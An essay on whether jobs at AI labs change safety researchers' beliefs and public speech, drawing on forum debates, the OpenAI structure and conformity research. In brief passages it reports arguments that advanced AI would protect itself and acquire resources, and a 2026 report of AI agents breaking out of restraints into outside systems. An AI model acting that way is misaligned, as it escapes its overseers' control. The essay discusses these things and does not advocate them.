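# How working at an AI lab might change safety researchers' beliefs and public speech

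## The worry, and the companies it was about

Between about 2015 and 2022, people who feared that advanced artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe argued over whether to take jobs at the companies building it. Many of them were machine-learning researchers, or were training to be, and the companies wanted to hire them. One objection, separate from how useful the work would be, was that a few years of friendly colleagues, good pay, company shares and a confidentiality agreement would make worried researchers less worried, or at least less outspoken.

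An *AI lab*, in this debate, is a company or nonprofit that builds the most capable AI systems. In those years the label mainly meant DeepMind, OpenAI and, from 2021, Anthropic. A *safety researcher* is someone who works to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm from humans losing control of them. Most of the other technical staff do *capabilities work*, which makes the systems more powerful. The two kinds of work overlap in practice. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it both safer in one respect and easier to sell.

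### Why people worried, and why the labs hired them

The case for danger starts from an old complaint that computers do what the programmer told them to do, not what the programmer meant. *Should AI Be Open?*, a December 2015 essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives the example of Google Maps, which still occasionally told people to drive off a cliff after years of work by excellent engineers. Google quietly patched it, but a system far more capable than its makers might not accept the patch. It might understand what they had intended and carry on anyway because it didn't want the same thing. Steve Omohundro had argued in a 2008 paper, "The Basic AI Drives", that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Rapid progress would make the problem worse. If AI went from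 the level of a cow to well past the level of a human in a short time, tests on the weak system would show little about the strong one. *Should AI Be Open?* makes clear that the argument depends on this condition, and that most of the danger goes away if progress is slow and systems are easily controlled.

The labs hired people who believed this partly because some of the labs' founders believed it too. The same essay describes AI progress as a race between "Dr. Good", who tests a system for as long as it takes to be sure of it, and "Dr. Amoral", who skips the testing and is therefore faster. The hope had always been that the careful team would have the advantage instead, because the best researchers would see the stakes and join it. A lab that thought of itself as the careful team had good reason to recruit worried people, and they had a reason to go. There was also a commercial motive,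 since a system that does what its user means is a better product. Even an employer with no fear of catastrophe would pay someone to study how to build one. A suspicious observer would add that employing such people makes a company look more responsible.

### Three employers

DeepMind was the oldest of the three. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started it in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. From then on, safety researchers at DeepMind worked for a subsidiary of one of the world's largest companies.

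OpenAI was founded as a deliberate contrast to for-profit companies such as Google. Its founding press release of 11 December 2015, reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), introduced a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Sam Altman, its co-chair with Elon Musk, told an interviewer that OpenAI could concentrate on the future of humanity because it was not "a for-profit company, like a Google". An early OpenAI web page described its 60 full-time staff as dedicated to the mission "regardless of the opportunities for selfish gain". In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, gave OpenAI $30 million. Some people who worried about AI disliked the project from the start. *Should AI Be Open?* objects to OpenAI's plan to publish its work because the most careless team in the world could then copy it. The essay assumes that the founders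 were sincere and well informed, and it does not suggest that working at OpenAI would change anyone's convictions.

OpenAI was solely a nonprofit for a little over three years. On 11 March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. It had decided to grow much faster than planned, and it expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and for "attracting and retaining talented people". Investors and employees could now earn a return up to a limit, and anything above the limit would go to the nonprofit. For the first round of investors, the limit was 100 times their investment. The new company had about 100 people, working mainly on capabilities, safety and policy. OpenAI said it was still working only on new technology, not commercial products.

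The people who designed this structure saw that money could bias judgement, at least at the top. Only a minority of the nonprofit's board could hold a financial stake at any one time, and members with a stake could not vote on decisions where the investors' interests and the mission might conflict. For ordinary staff, the safeguard was an agreement, signed by every employee, that the company's duty to its Charter, a published statement of principles, came before some or all of that employee's own stake. Such an agreement determines whose claim wins in a dispute, but it can't change how someone with a stake reads the evidence on whether the company is dangerous, which was what worried critics of lab jobs.

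OpenAI became a very different employer after it released ChatGPT in late 2022. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated mission alongside profit, under a plan that OpenAI announced on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The Foundation's 26 per cent stake was worth roughly $130 billion when the change took effect, implying a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. The shares are now ordinary stock, without the old cap on returns.

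Dario and Daniela Amodei founded Anthropic in 2021 with several others who, like them, had left OpenAI in late 2020 or early 2021, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. Anthropic too has an unusual structure. Kahn (2026) wrote in October, in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, that a trust controls the company's board and that a planned sale of shares to the public will put growing pressure on this arrangement.

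The job has changed a great deal, though the argument about it is much the same. Someone who joined OpenAI in 2016 joined a few dozen people with no product to sell, while a recruit in 2026 joins one of the most valuable companies in the world. Evidence about how the job affected people in 2016 may not apply to recruits in 2026, especially since the financial incentives have grown.

### Co-option, from the Tennessee Valley to AI

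Critics of lab jobs often used the word *co-option*, which here means absorbing critics into an organisation in a way that weakens their criticism, whether or not anyone intends it. The idea comes from the American sociologist Philip Selznick, whose 1949 book *TVA and the Grass Roots* studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and supplied electricity in a poor part of the American South. The agency could take land and move families off it, so it badly needed local support and brought local associations into its work. Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, quotes the definition Selznick drew from the case, in which an organisation co-opts when it takes "new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" to avert threats to "its stability or existence".

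Selznick distinguished formal from informal co-option. In formal co-option, the local groups got a public role and a share of the responsibility for what the agency did, but little of its power. In informal co-option, the agency gave way to groups that were already strong. It largely handed its farm programme to the region's agricultural colleges and the farming interests allied with them, and its own policy moved closer to theirs. Informal co-option matters for the AI debate because the newcomers changed the organisation.

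The AI usage of "co-option" is looser than Selznick's. He meant bringing newcomers into the leadership to remove a threat. Most safety researchers take a staff job and decide rather little, and the AI worry would stand even if every manager at the lab sincerely wanted to hear criticism. The largest difference is that Selznick wrote about changes in groups and policies, while the AI worry concerns what one person believes and is willing to say. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) credits his book with leading scholars to study organisations as sites of political struggle between interest groups. Selznick's general theory of organisations fits the AI worry better. As Betz summarises it, shared belief and sentiment hold an organisation together, and the socialisation of new members does much to keep it going.

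A case closer to Selznick's original meaning came on 9 September 2026, when Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher who had left OpenAI around 2021, joined the board of its nonprofit and the board's Safety and Security Committee. This clearly gave him a place in the "policy determining structure". Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) set the appointment against a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their restraints and entered outside computer systems. Whether the appointment was co-option in the critical sense depends on what happens to Christiano's criticism afterwards. On his first day, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

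### One researcher, three outcomes

The worry that "the job will change them" conflates three different things, each of which could happen to Ruth, an invented researcher. In 2018, Ruth thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, and a few times a year she publishes a blog post criticising one lab for moving too fast. That lab offers her a job on its safety team, and she accepts. By 2021, nobody on the team publishes such criticism, and its members sound calmer in public than worried people elsewhere.

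Suppose Ruth's *belief has changed*, and she now thinks the chance is 5 per cent. She would give a journalist and her sister the same number, and mean it. She may have learned something true from three years of working with systems that outsiders have never seen. Or she may have slipped into *motivated reasoning*, weighing the evidence to reach a comfortable or profitable conclusion, or into *social conformity*, moving towards the opinion of the people around her. All of these would probably feel like learning to Ruth. A related change is *value drift*, a gradual shift in aims or convictions that the person would not have endorsed at the start. Ruth might still say 20 per cent but have come to care more about her lab beating its rivals than about anyone slowing down.

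Ruth may also *hold the same belief but no longer voice it publicly*. Her estimate is still 20 per cent, and she talks to her sister about it at length. She has stopped publishing because her contract forbids it, because she likes her manager, or because she thinks raising the issue quietly in a meeting will do more good than a blog post. If nobody has ordered her to keep quiet, this is *self-censorship*. She might well start posting again if she left and no contract still bound her.

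In the remaining version, only the *membership has changed*. Ruth loses an argument about a product launch in 2020, resigns, and goes on writing exactly as before. The lab replaces her with someone whose estimate was already 5 per cent at the interview. This is a *selection effect*, a difference between groups that comes from who enters and who leaves. Selection can also happen before hiring. If the people who distrust labs most never apply, a lab's safety staff will be less worried than other safety researchers from their first day, before the job could have changed them.

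An outside observer can easily see the same result in all three cases. If the team has ten people, five whose estimate is 20 per cent and five whose estimate is 5 per cent, and all of them say what they think, a survey of their estimates finds an average of 12.5 per cent. The average falls to 8 if three of the worried members sincerely lower their estimates to 5. It also falls to 8 if those three still believe 20 but answer 5 because the survey has their names on it, or if they resign and three people at 5 replace them. The critical blog posts from inside the lab also stop in all three cases.

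Outsiders rarely have the evidence to tell these cases apart. They can detect a change of membership fairly well by following the same people over several years, since resignations are often public. Separating a changed belief from an unspoken one is harder because it takes an honest private answer, and the people best placed to give one have a reason to be careful. The cases also need different remedies. Looser contracts might free a silent Ruth to speak but would make no difference if she had sincerely changed her mind, and a lab that has lost its worried staff would have to persuade some of them to come back. One outcome can also lead to another, since a person who says "5" in public for long enough may come to believe it.

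### The opposing hope

People who favoured lab jobs thought that researchers could change the labs more than the labs changed them, and they had good reasons. In early 2019 a single recruit to OpenAI made up about 1% of the company, and safety was one of its three main areas of work. Insiders can study systems before release and argue about decisions that outsiders learn of only once they are announced. If the lab is going to build the technology anyway, having no worried people on staff may be the worst arrangement, and it is arguably worthwhile for a researcher to become a little less alarmed if she makes the company much more careful. The farm interests Selznick described show that newcomers can change an organisation, although they already had power, which a junior researcher lacks. Christiano expressed a similar hope from a more senior position in 2026, writing that "if OpenAI rises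 to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk". A day earlier, Ammon News reported, Jacob Coxon had made the opposite choice, resigning from Anthropic to draw attention to what Coxon considered irresponsible development. Christiano did not ask readers to take his presence on the board as reassurance, and wrote that the rest of the world should judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

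## How the worry was voiced from 2015 to 2022

The first public critics of OpenAI argued about whether the organisation should exist and whether its plan made sense. They said little about how working there might change a person. Most of the argument took place on personal blogs and two discussion sites: LessWrong, which grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on reasoning and AI, and the Effective Altruism Forum, for people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Warnings about careers and self-deception appeared gradually, often in comments on posts about other topics.

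### A bad plan by good people

Scott Alexander wrote *Should AI Be Open?* within a week of OpenAI's launch in December 2015. It opens with a parable. Some far-sighted people in the 1920s fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb, so they invent a version that anyone can build from Model T engine parts and send the instructions to every household. But a bomb assembled slightly wrong destroys the hemisphere, and within a week both hemispheres are gone.

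OpenAI's plan to publish its work was similarly meant to prevent a monopoly. Sam Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that many AIs, most of them controlled by decent people, would stop the occasional bad actor. Alexander thought this would achieve very little. If AI improved slowly, a dominant company would be a familiar nuisance, like Microsoft in its heyday, and competitors or governments could deal with it. If AI improved very fast, nobody would control the systems for long enough to benefit from owning one.

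Alexander considered three reasons why people who understood the danger might have chosen this plan. He hoped that they knew something he didn't, or had made a simple mistake that they would soon correct. He feared that competition had become so fierce that OpenAI was "an act of desperation". All three explanations concern the founders' knowledge or circumstances. Alexander also declined to question the decisions of people he considered smarter and better informed. He was an outsider with no contract or salary at stake, but he was already softening his criticism out of respect for the founders.

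### Hoffman's puzzle

In spring 2017, the blogger Ben Hoffman made a broader attack in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He considered two cases, one in which OpenAI's work could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and one in which it could not.

If OpenAI was a credible rival, DeepMind could no longer count on the comfortable lead that had given it time to stop and check its work. Each team would have a reason to skip some safety work and finish first, because each trusts itself more than it trusts the other. Seeing the other hurry would make each hurry more. Like Alexander, Hoffman also objected to OpenAI's plan to publish its results.

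Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's work had little to do with superintelligence. In that case, OpenAI would do harm by drawing support away from groups working on the long-term problem, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit where Yudkowsky worked. Someone newly persuaded that AI was dangerous would look for a place to help and find a large, famous organisation that was mostly making AI more capable.

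Hoffman then asks, "Why do good inputs turn bad?" Hoffman thought OpenAI's founders wanted to do good and that many of its staff seemed sincerely worried about safety, including Paul Christiano, a former housemate whom Hoffman describes as one of the most careful thinkers in the field. But Hoffman could not see how that concern made sense alongside excellent capabilities work in the same organisation. After many conversations with people who worried about AI, Hoffman had found nobody willing to defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion.

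Hoffman called this very puzzling but offered no theory about colleagues, pay or gradual persuasion. It suggests another possibility besides the three things that might have happened to Ruth. A researcher could keep her estimate of the risk and continue to state it in public, yet still work to strengthen a project she would have advised against. If Hoffman was right about OpenAI, her job could do harm without her changing at all.

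Christiano, who by then worked at OpenAI but was writing for himself, disputed that condition in the blog's comments in 2017. He wrote that one more lab makes coordination a little harder, all else equal, but that a well-intentioned newcomer is nearly as likely to improve it. He asked what Hoffman would have done if he had been in Elon Musk's position and believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to act destructively. He thought OpenAI's openness mattered little, because future competitors would need computing hardware and researchers far more than access to results from 2017. He also mildly criticized his employer in public, conceding to the critics that OpenAI was not then investing much in alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and that he would have preferred it to communicate differently about openness.

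Another commenter offered some support for the hope that worried recruits would change the labs. This person wrote that openness had already become a background value at OpenAI, which staff respected only as long as it was safe, largely because safety-minded people had been willing to work there. The commenter claimed that everyone close to the matter agreed. Hoffman objected that the company was still promising openness in public, and that private hints from insiders were worth little compared with institutional incentives and public commitments. The disagreement is hard to settle from outside because the evidence that insiders were having an effect consisted of things they told their friends.

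Hoffman also posted *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* on LessWrong, where one reader thanked Hoffman for saying what many people were presumably "thinking privately", and suggested that Musk's status made them uncomfortable about pointing out his mistake. Most of these people did not work for OpenAI. If the reader was right, some of the self-censorship that critics later blamed on lab jobs was already common among people who had never had one, so a safety team's silence is weaker evidence about the effects of employment than it looks.

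### An early warning about careers

Sarah Constantin made the psychological argument on 4 April 2017, in a comment under Hoffman's essay. Constantin thought that making superintelligent AI safe would require new fields of mathematics or computer science. Christiano was working on the easier problem of controlling systems built with roughly the existing methods of machine learning. Constantin did not object to starting with an easier problem, but worried that OpenAI's size and visibility would lead technical people to believe it was the whole problem.

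Researchers have an incentive to think that safety is tractable with the tools they already have, an idea Constantin called a "dangerously seductive meme". If safety research is much like ordinary machine learning, a young researcher can take a doctorate in machine learning, move to a large company, work on safety for a while, and move back without harming their career. If Constantin was right about how difficult safety is, the same person might have to give up professional success to work on what mattered.

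The comment clearly describes motivated reasoning, but it is about careers in machine learning in general. The incentive would affect a student choosing a thesis topic as well as an OpenAI employee, so it could determine who applies to a lab before the lab has influenced them. Constantin named nobody whose opinion had shifted, and one detail in the comment suggests that opinion came before affiliation. Holden Karnofsky, who was about to join OpenAI's board, had been optimistic about a comparatively simple approach to safety as early as 2012, three years before OpenAI existed.

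A convenient belief can also be correct. The most powerful AI systems of the following decade came from machine learning, so machine learning skills proved useful, though this does not settle how hard the systems are to make safe. Christiano replied to Constantin that MIRI's researchers did not consider his problem too easy. They thought his approach could not work at all, while he gave it about an even chance.

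### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI provoked Hoffman and Constantin. It was the foundation's largest grant up to that time, and it gave Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, a seat on OpenAI's board. According to Hoffman, the sum exceeded the foundation's recent grants to MIRI and three other AI safety organisations combined.

The foundation was mainly paying for influence. *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017) quotes its explanation that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership", in particular the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Some people had called the seat cheap because $30 million was only 3 per cent of the billion dollars that OpenAI's backers had promised. Hoffman concluded that it was expensive, reasoning that if the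 money hardly mattered to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, most obviously the public support of the leading funder in AI safety.

Commenters objected to this. One pointed out that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the recruits it wanted, and asked for evidence that it needed anyone's endorsement. Another noted that the billion dollars had been pledged but not necessarily received, so $30 million might have been a substantial sum after all. Hoffman replied that in that case the foundation had materially enlarged an organisation whose mission increased the risk.

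Hoffman's best point was that people could mistake critics' silence about OpenAI for agreement. Hoffman predicted that within a year or so, someone deciding how to help with AI safety would see that Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI and take this as an endorsement. Open Philanthropy also funded OpenAI's natural critics, such as MIRI, and if they didn't speak out clearly, the newcomer would assume they agreed. On this account, a lab that shares a funder with a critic can gain protection from criticism without hiring the critic. The mechanism was plausible but untested, since Hoffman had no example of a grantee who had held back.

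Dario Amodei and Christiano both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Constantin described them as Karnofsky's long-time friends and roommates, and wrote that from the outside the grant "looks like nepotism". Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, and both Amodeis rose to vice-president level at OpenAI after the grant. Constantin thought it natural to consider one's friends for a grant, as long as an impersonal test decided who got it, but the foundation had published no comparison of OpenAI with other organisations or individual researchers. A commenter who disclosed a friendship with Dario Amodei replied that the other leading developers were companies or governments and could not accept donations, and that grants were not meant to be prizes in a fair contest.

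This commenter, who writes as Aceso Under Glass, also disclosed knowing things from Amodei that could not be shared, and having relied on him for an opinion about AI risk since before he joined OpenAI. Through this kind of trust, a lab job can affect the beliefs of people who don't work there. If Amodei's view had shifted at work, for good reasons or bad, a friend outside the company would have shifted too, with no access to the evidence.

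Later complaints on the Effective Altruism Forum focused on how the foundation handled such ties. It disclosed relationships publicly until August 2017, then only internally by default, and it did not require staff with a conflict of interest to recuse themselves. One critic took no position on whether the OpenAI grant was unprincipled, but thought arrangements like this damaged trust and made it hard for people to get serious concerns heard.

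The grant also resembles what Philip Selznick saw in the Tennessee Valley more closely than an ordinary staff job does. OpenAI brought Karnofsky, an influential outsider who might have become a critic, onto the board that set its policy. Karnofsky, in turn, joined to change OpenAI. In an interview quoted in the forum thread *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, he said that the seat was meant to last a few years and to help with governance at a crucial early time.

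Whether it helped is unclear. A contributor to another thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, recalled that Altman had been relaxed, and had seemed closer to making a friendly invitation than to selling a seat. That weakens the idea that the seat was a calculated way to buy respectability, although co-option in the broad sense can happen without calculation. Someone else in the thread cautioned that it is hard to show what any board member changed. Critics became harsher with hindsight. In *Stephen Fowler's Shortform*, Fowler endorsed the view that the grant was "obviously ex ante bad", meaning bad given what people knew at the time, and that everyone involved deserved less trust. Another user objected that such a verdict needed a more thorough argument, and Fowler accepted that the reasons needed spelling out.

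### From the company to the people who stayed

The subject came up again on LessWrong on 11 August 2020, after OpenAI had become a partly commercial company and soon after it announced its language model GPT-3. A user asked whether the company's work would unintentionally increase existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. One of the two most popular answers recommended that people work at OpenAI, and the other welcomed Christiano's research there on training models with human ratings of their output. At the time, many people in that community regarded OpenAI's safety team as a good place for a worried researcher to work. Years later, participants argued over whether those answers supported the company or gave a mixed verdict on it, since someone can think a company is harmful and still want careful people inside it.

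The mood changed in 2021, after much of that safety team had left. Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that nothing else its participants had done with their lives mattered by comparison. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum responded by asking why readers weren't more alarmed. It listed steps an alarmed person might take, such as ending donations to OpenAI and no longer advertising its non-safety jobs. The most drastic was to persuade other AI organisations not to hire anyone still in a non-safety role at OpenAI after January 2022. The author did not advocate these steps, but wanted to know why others weren't advocating them.

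These proposals extended the criticism to individual employees, but they were meant to penalize people for staying, not to warn them about how staying would change them. Safety staff were exempt. Even a very angry critic of OpenAI in 2021 assumed that a safety researcher there was still on the right side.

Some readers replied in defense of restraint. One argued that because OpenAI was one of the world's top labs, its cooperation with people worried about AI was very valuable, and a careless attack could lose as much of that cooperation as a careful one while achieving less. The same reader suggested asking the researchers who had left what their departure meant. The post's author spent about an hour looking for contact details, found five addresses, and wrote to all of them. The author had also overlooked that Jan Leike had joined OpenAI that year and was running an alignment team. Geoffrey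 Irving, who led a safety team at DeepMind and had left OpenAI in 2019, said information was lacking because former insiders with a negative impression of OpenAI felt unable to speak freely.

A LessWrong thread from 9 October 2021, *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, turned into an argument about whether to discuss the company in public. One participant preferred private meetings, because outsiders didn't understand OpenAI's plans or incentives, and because many of its employees had come from the LessWrong community and would feel that their friends were plotting against them. The participant thought that staff who were already considering leaving might then go, and that those who remained would be more loyal to the company and less inclined to listen. This selection effect would result from friends outside the lab criticising it, whereas usually the lab's own conduct drives worried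 staff out.

Another person in the thread had once held the same view, trusting that well-meaning people were privately working out what was useful to say. That person had since lost much of this trust, and thought that private channels between organisations did not work well enough to replace public debate. A different contributor expected LessWrong to handle the conversation better than most communities. The pressure to keep quiet came from friendship and from a theory about what would be most effective, as no lab had ordered anyone in the dispute to stay silent. Both pressures are stronger for someone who works with those friends every day.

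### Parties, politeness and an awkward question

In 2022 a pseudonymous user of the Effective Altruism Forum asked why community gatherings kept including people who worked on AI capabilities or sold AI products. The user wrote that nearly everyone there seemed to agree such work was extremely harmful, yet the social rules required guests to treat it as a normal job. The user compared it to lobbying for the nuclear arms industry and thought ostracism would be reasonable. The user found it strangest that the community hadn't fought over this. If even a fifth of its members believed the work was terrible, there should have been a fierce row followed by a truce. The user had just asked someone who sold AI about the ethics of it and had received a largely indifferent response.

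This complaint is much closer to the worry about individuals than Hoffman's essay is, because it describes how a judgement can weaken while everyone still nominally holds it. People want to be charitable to those in the room, so it becomes rude to raise the subject. After enough parties, the work no longer feels as if it needs defending. The user had noticed this among people who mostly did not share an office with the employees, and admitted they might be wrong about what the community believed.

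Most of the replies favoured tolerance. If worried people avoided the leading labs, less worried people would take the jobs, and insiders had already built safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Capabilities researchers vastly outnumbered the safety community, so shunning them might turn them against it. Several people defended capabilities work as training for a later move into safety. One reader asked how many people had adopted this plan and how many of them had gone on to work in safety, but nobody in the thread had a figure. Without one, the plan is hard to tell apart from a rationalisation for taking an attractive job, and value drift would do harm through such rationalisations.

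The original poster ran a crypto investment group whose members had promised in advance to give away everything they made above $2 million after tax. The poster suggested that people could make similarly specific promises before starting capabilities work, and that the community could withhold the benefit of the doubt from anyone who hadn't. Others could then compare a person's later conduct with an early, public promise. This would help less if the person's beliefs sincerely changed, since someone who no longer thinks the work is dangerous will see no point in keeping a promise to leave it.

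Four years later, someone who had argued for tolerance in that thread returned to say that the poster had been much closer to the truth. This person added that it would have been even better to ask whether anyone could clearly separate safety research from capabilities research. If nobody can, the exemption that critics kept granting to safety staff is hard to justify, and so is treating their colleagues as morally different.

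This record is thin. Apart from the essays by Alexander and Hoffman, it consists largely of what users of a few websites, some of them pseudonymous, were willing to write in forum posts and comments. Other early warnings about individuals may well exist in old comment threads, and people surely made some in private. A participant in the 2022 discussion gave one reason why such warnings would be scarce in public: they felt comfortable criticising a big organisation but not individual researchers, whom it seemed better to try to persuade. It is also more awkward to tell a friend that a salary may be biasing their judgement than to criticise OpenAI's strategy in public.

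Explicit warnings about how lab work might affect the researcher mostly come from the end of the period. A 2019 essay examined the incentives behind predictions that powerful AI was close, and in August 2022 a forum user brought up non-disparagement clauses. The same year 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, published advisers' views on whether to take jobs that advance AI capabilities. The advisers were anonymous, so readers could not check whether any of them worked at a lab.

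## Colleagues, friends and self-justification

Two of the anonymous advisers 80,000 Hours consulted in 2022 described how a lab job might change the person who takes it. The organisation had put a question about capabilities jobs to 22 people it considered well informed, and the 11 replies make up most of its *Anonymous advice*. A Portuguese translation, Hilton's *Conselhos anônimos* (2022), is dated October 2022.

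Expert 1 wrote from experience that people at labs doing capabilities work tend to "have or develop" the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that motivated reasoning and social conformity explain a significant part of this. Some of these people may have been optimistic before they arrived, and Expert 1 did not say how many. Expert 4 warned readers about value drift and sketched how it might happen. Someone joins OpenAI or DeepMind to learn machine learning, makes friends with AI researchers, and comes to appreciate what the systems can do. They end up agreeing with some reason for thinking the risk is overblown, without ever hearing an argument that would have persuaded them when they joined. Expert 4 "would not be surprised" to hear such a story, which is weaker evidence than having heard one.

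### How it might go for Ruth

Each step would feel ordinary to Ruth, the invented researcher who joined a lab in 2018 with an estimate of 20 per cent. She has moved cities for the job, so her colleagues become her friends. An engineer who thinks catastrophe is science fiction stayed until ten at night to help her fix a training run, and she finds it hard to keep believing that someone like that is doing something terrible. The systems impress her, but she also sees them fail in silly ways every day, and after a year of restarting crashed jobs she finds it harder to picture one overpowering humanity. The old arguments feel less pressing to her, even though nothing she has seen is really an argument about much more capable systems.

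Meanwhile she sees less of her old friends. She is tired in the evenings, there are things about work that she can't tell them, and they keep asking why she works there. She needs an answer, and after repeating it many times she has a fairly good one. She says that her lab is more careful than its rivals and that the problem is turning out to be more tractable than people thought. Both claims may be true, but she went looking for them because she already had the job, and the colleagues she eats lunch with don't have much reason to challenge them. In 2021 she sincerely puts the risk at 10 per cent.

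In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a researcher about to join a lab's safety team wrote that, as a rule of thumb, people should expect their views to move towards the median of what they read and whom they talk to, unless they are very sure of those views and extremely good at arguing for them. The researcher thought the change might come too slowly to notice. Suppose Ruth puts the risk at 20 per cent, everyone around her puts it at 5 per cent, and each month she closes 3 per cent of the remaining gap. She moves by less than half a point in the first month and by less in each later month, but after three years she is at 10 per cent. The 3 per cent is made up, but any small, steady pull would work in the same way.

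Long hours would probably make this worse. Remmelt Ellen argued in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) that working long hours at a for-profit company, among people on similar pay, is bad for a researcher's judgment about safety. Ellen's example was a safety researcher at a lab who offered to read a comprehensive outline of the problem of controlling advanced AI, mentioned being low on energy and suggested a reminder, but never replied when Ellen sent one. People who work elsewhere also fail to get to long documents, so the example doesn't show that the lab was the cause.

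### Going along with the group

The best-known evidence that people go along with a group comes from Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s. A student sat in a room with six to eight others and said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were working for Asch, and on certain trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the student's turn. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 students gave wrong answers on 36.8 per cent of those trials. Bond and Smith's 1996 meta-analysis of 44 close replications put the average at 25 per cent.

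Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2021 with 210 people recruited on the University of Bern campus. Each sat with five confederates, who gave the wrong answer on six of the ten comparisons. The error rate on those six was 33 per cent, and 25 per cent in a second group that earned one Swiss franc for every correct answer. The participants then answered five yes-or-no questions about politics, again after hearing most of the confederates. When the confederates said yes to more power for trade unions, 72 per cent of participants agreed, against 29 per cent when the confederates said no. The gap averaged 38 percentage points over the five questions.

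The political questions match Ruth's situation most closely, because her estimate is also an opinion that nobody can check against a known answer. Difficulty may matter too. In a 1996 study by Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader describe, a reward for accuracy roughly halved conformity on an easy eyewitness task but increased it on a hard one. The study is weak evidence, because it had only 90 participants and other studies of payment conflict with it, but it suggests that someone who badly wants to be right about a hard question may rely on other people more. The majority's identity also seems to matter. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 experiment by Ušto and colleagues in Bosnia and Herzegovina, in which political science students conformed more when the majority came from their own group.

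These experiments are much weaker evidence about belief. Asch's students answered aloud, and many of those who named the wrong line presumably knew it was wrong. If Ruth behaved as they did, she would say 10 per cent at lunch and still think 20, which is closer to self-censorship than to a changed mind. The Bern participants sat among strangers and, as Franzen and Mader point out, may rarely have thought about the political statements before. Ruth has thought about AI risk for years. She can argue back, and her colleagues do not all agree with one another. But her exposure lasts for years instead of 40 minutes, and she cares what her colleagues think of her.

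Face-to-face discussion is a better model of lunch with colleagues. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) asked people for their opinion on a local political issue before and after a group discussion of 30 to 45 minutes. Of those who took part in a discussion, 38 per cent changed their opinion, compared with 8 per cent of those who only received written information against their view. The study had only 58 participants, so the exact figures don't mean much. Mallinson and Hatemi also cite work by Levitan and Verhulst in which people's political attitudes stayed changed after they had met a group that unanimously opposed them. So at least some people probably do change their minds, rather than just agreeing to be polite.

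Status adds a pressure that none of these experiments measured. Jasmine Sun, a journalist who has spent time among AI researchers in San Francisco, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded on 4 June 2026 that "doomer" had become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label. It suggests a passive pessimist who would have vetoed the Industrial Revolution. Sun mainly worried that the label puts impressionable young people off safety work. She thought technical safety research suffered less, partly because respected pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton had warned about AI's dangers. Ruth's specialty might therefore protect her a little, at least while she sticks to technical questions and doesn't call for a slowdown.

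### Justifying the job

Ruth believes that AI might cause a catastrophe, and she helps a company build it. The psychologist Leon Festinger called this kind of conflict cognitive dissonance. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* outlines his theory that people find such conflicts unpleasant, try to reduce them, and avoid information that would make them worse. Ruth could remove the conflict by resigning or by deciding that the risk is small. The theory would also explain why she puts off dinner with her most worried friend.

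Festinger and James Carlsmith published the classic test in 1959. Students spent an hour on deliberately dull tasks, such as turning pegs. The experimenter then offered some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks had been enjoyable. Afterwards, all the students rated the tasks from -5 to +5. Each group had 20 students, and the average rating was +1.35 among those paid $1, -0.05 among those paid $20, and -0.45 among those who had told no lie. Festinger and Carlsmith reasoned that $20 was enough to justify the lie but $1 was not, so the students paid $1 came to believe what they had said.

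The 1959 result implies that high pay at AI labs should reduce the need for self-justification, because well-paid employees can point to the money as a reason for working there. The need would be greatest for someone who gave up a better salary in 2016 to join a nonprofit with a noble mission. Money may bias judgement in other ways, but the result doesn't support the idea that a bigger salary makes people rationalise more.

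Later researchers usually varied freedom of choice instead of the reward. They asked students to write an essay against their own opinion, and either stressed that this was voluntary or told them to do it. In theory, those who chose freely have no excuse for what they wrote and should change their minds more. The studies were often tiny. In one by Croyle and Cooper in 1983, with ten people per group, the groups differed by 2.4 standard deviations, several times the typical difference in social psychology.

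Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a version of that study in 39 laboratories across 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. They found no significant difference in attitudes between people who had freely chosen to write an essay against their own view and people who had been instructed to. Attitudes after such an essay did, however, differ from attitudes after an essay on a neutral subject.

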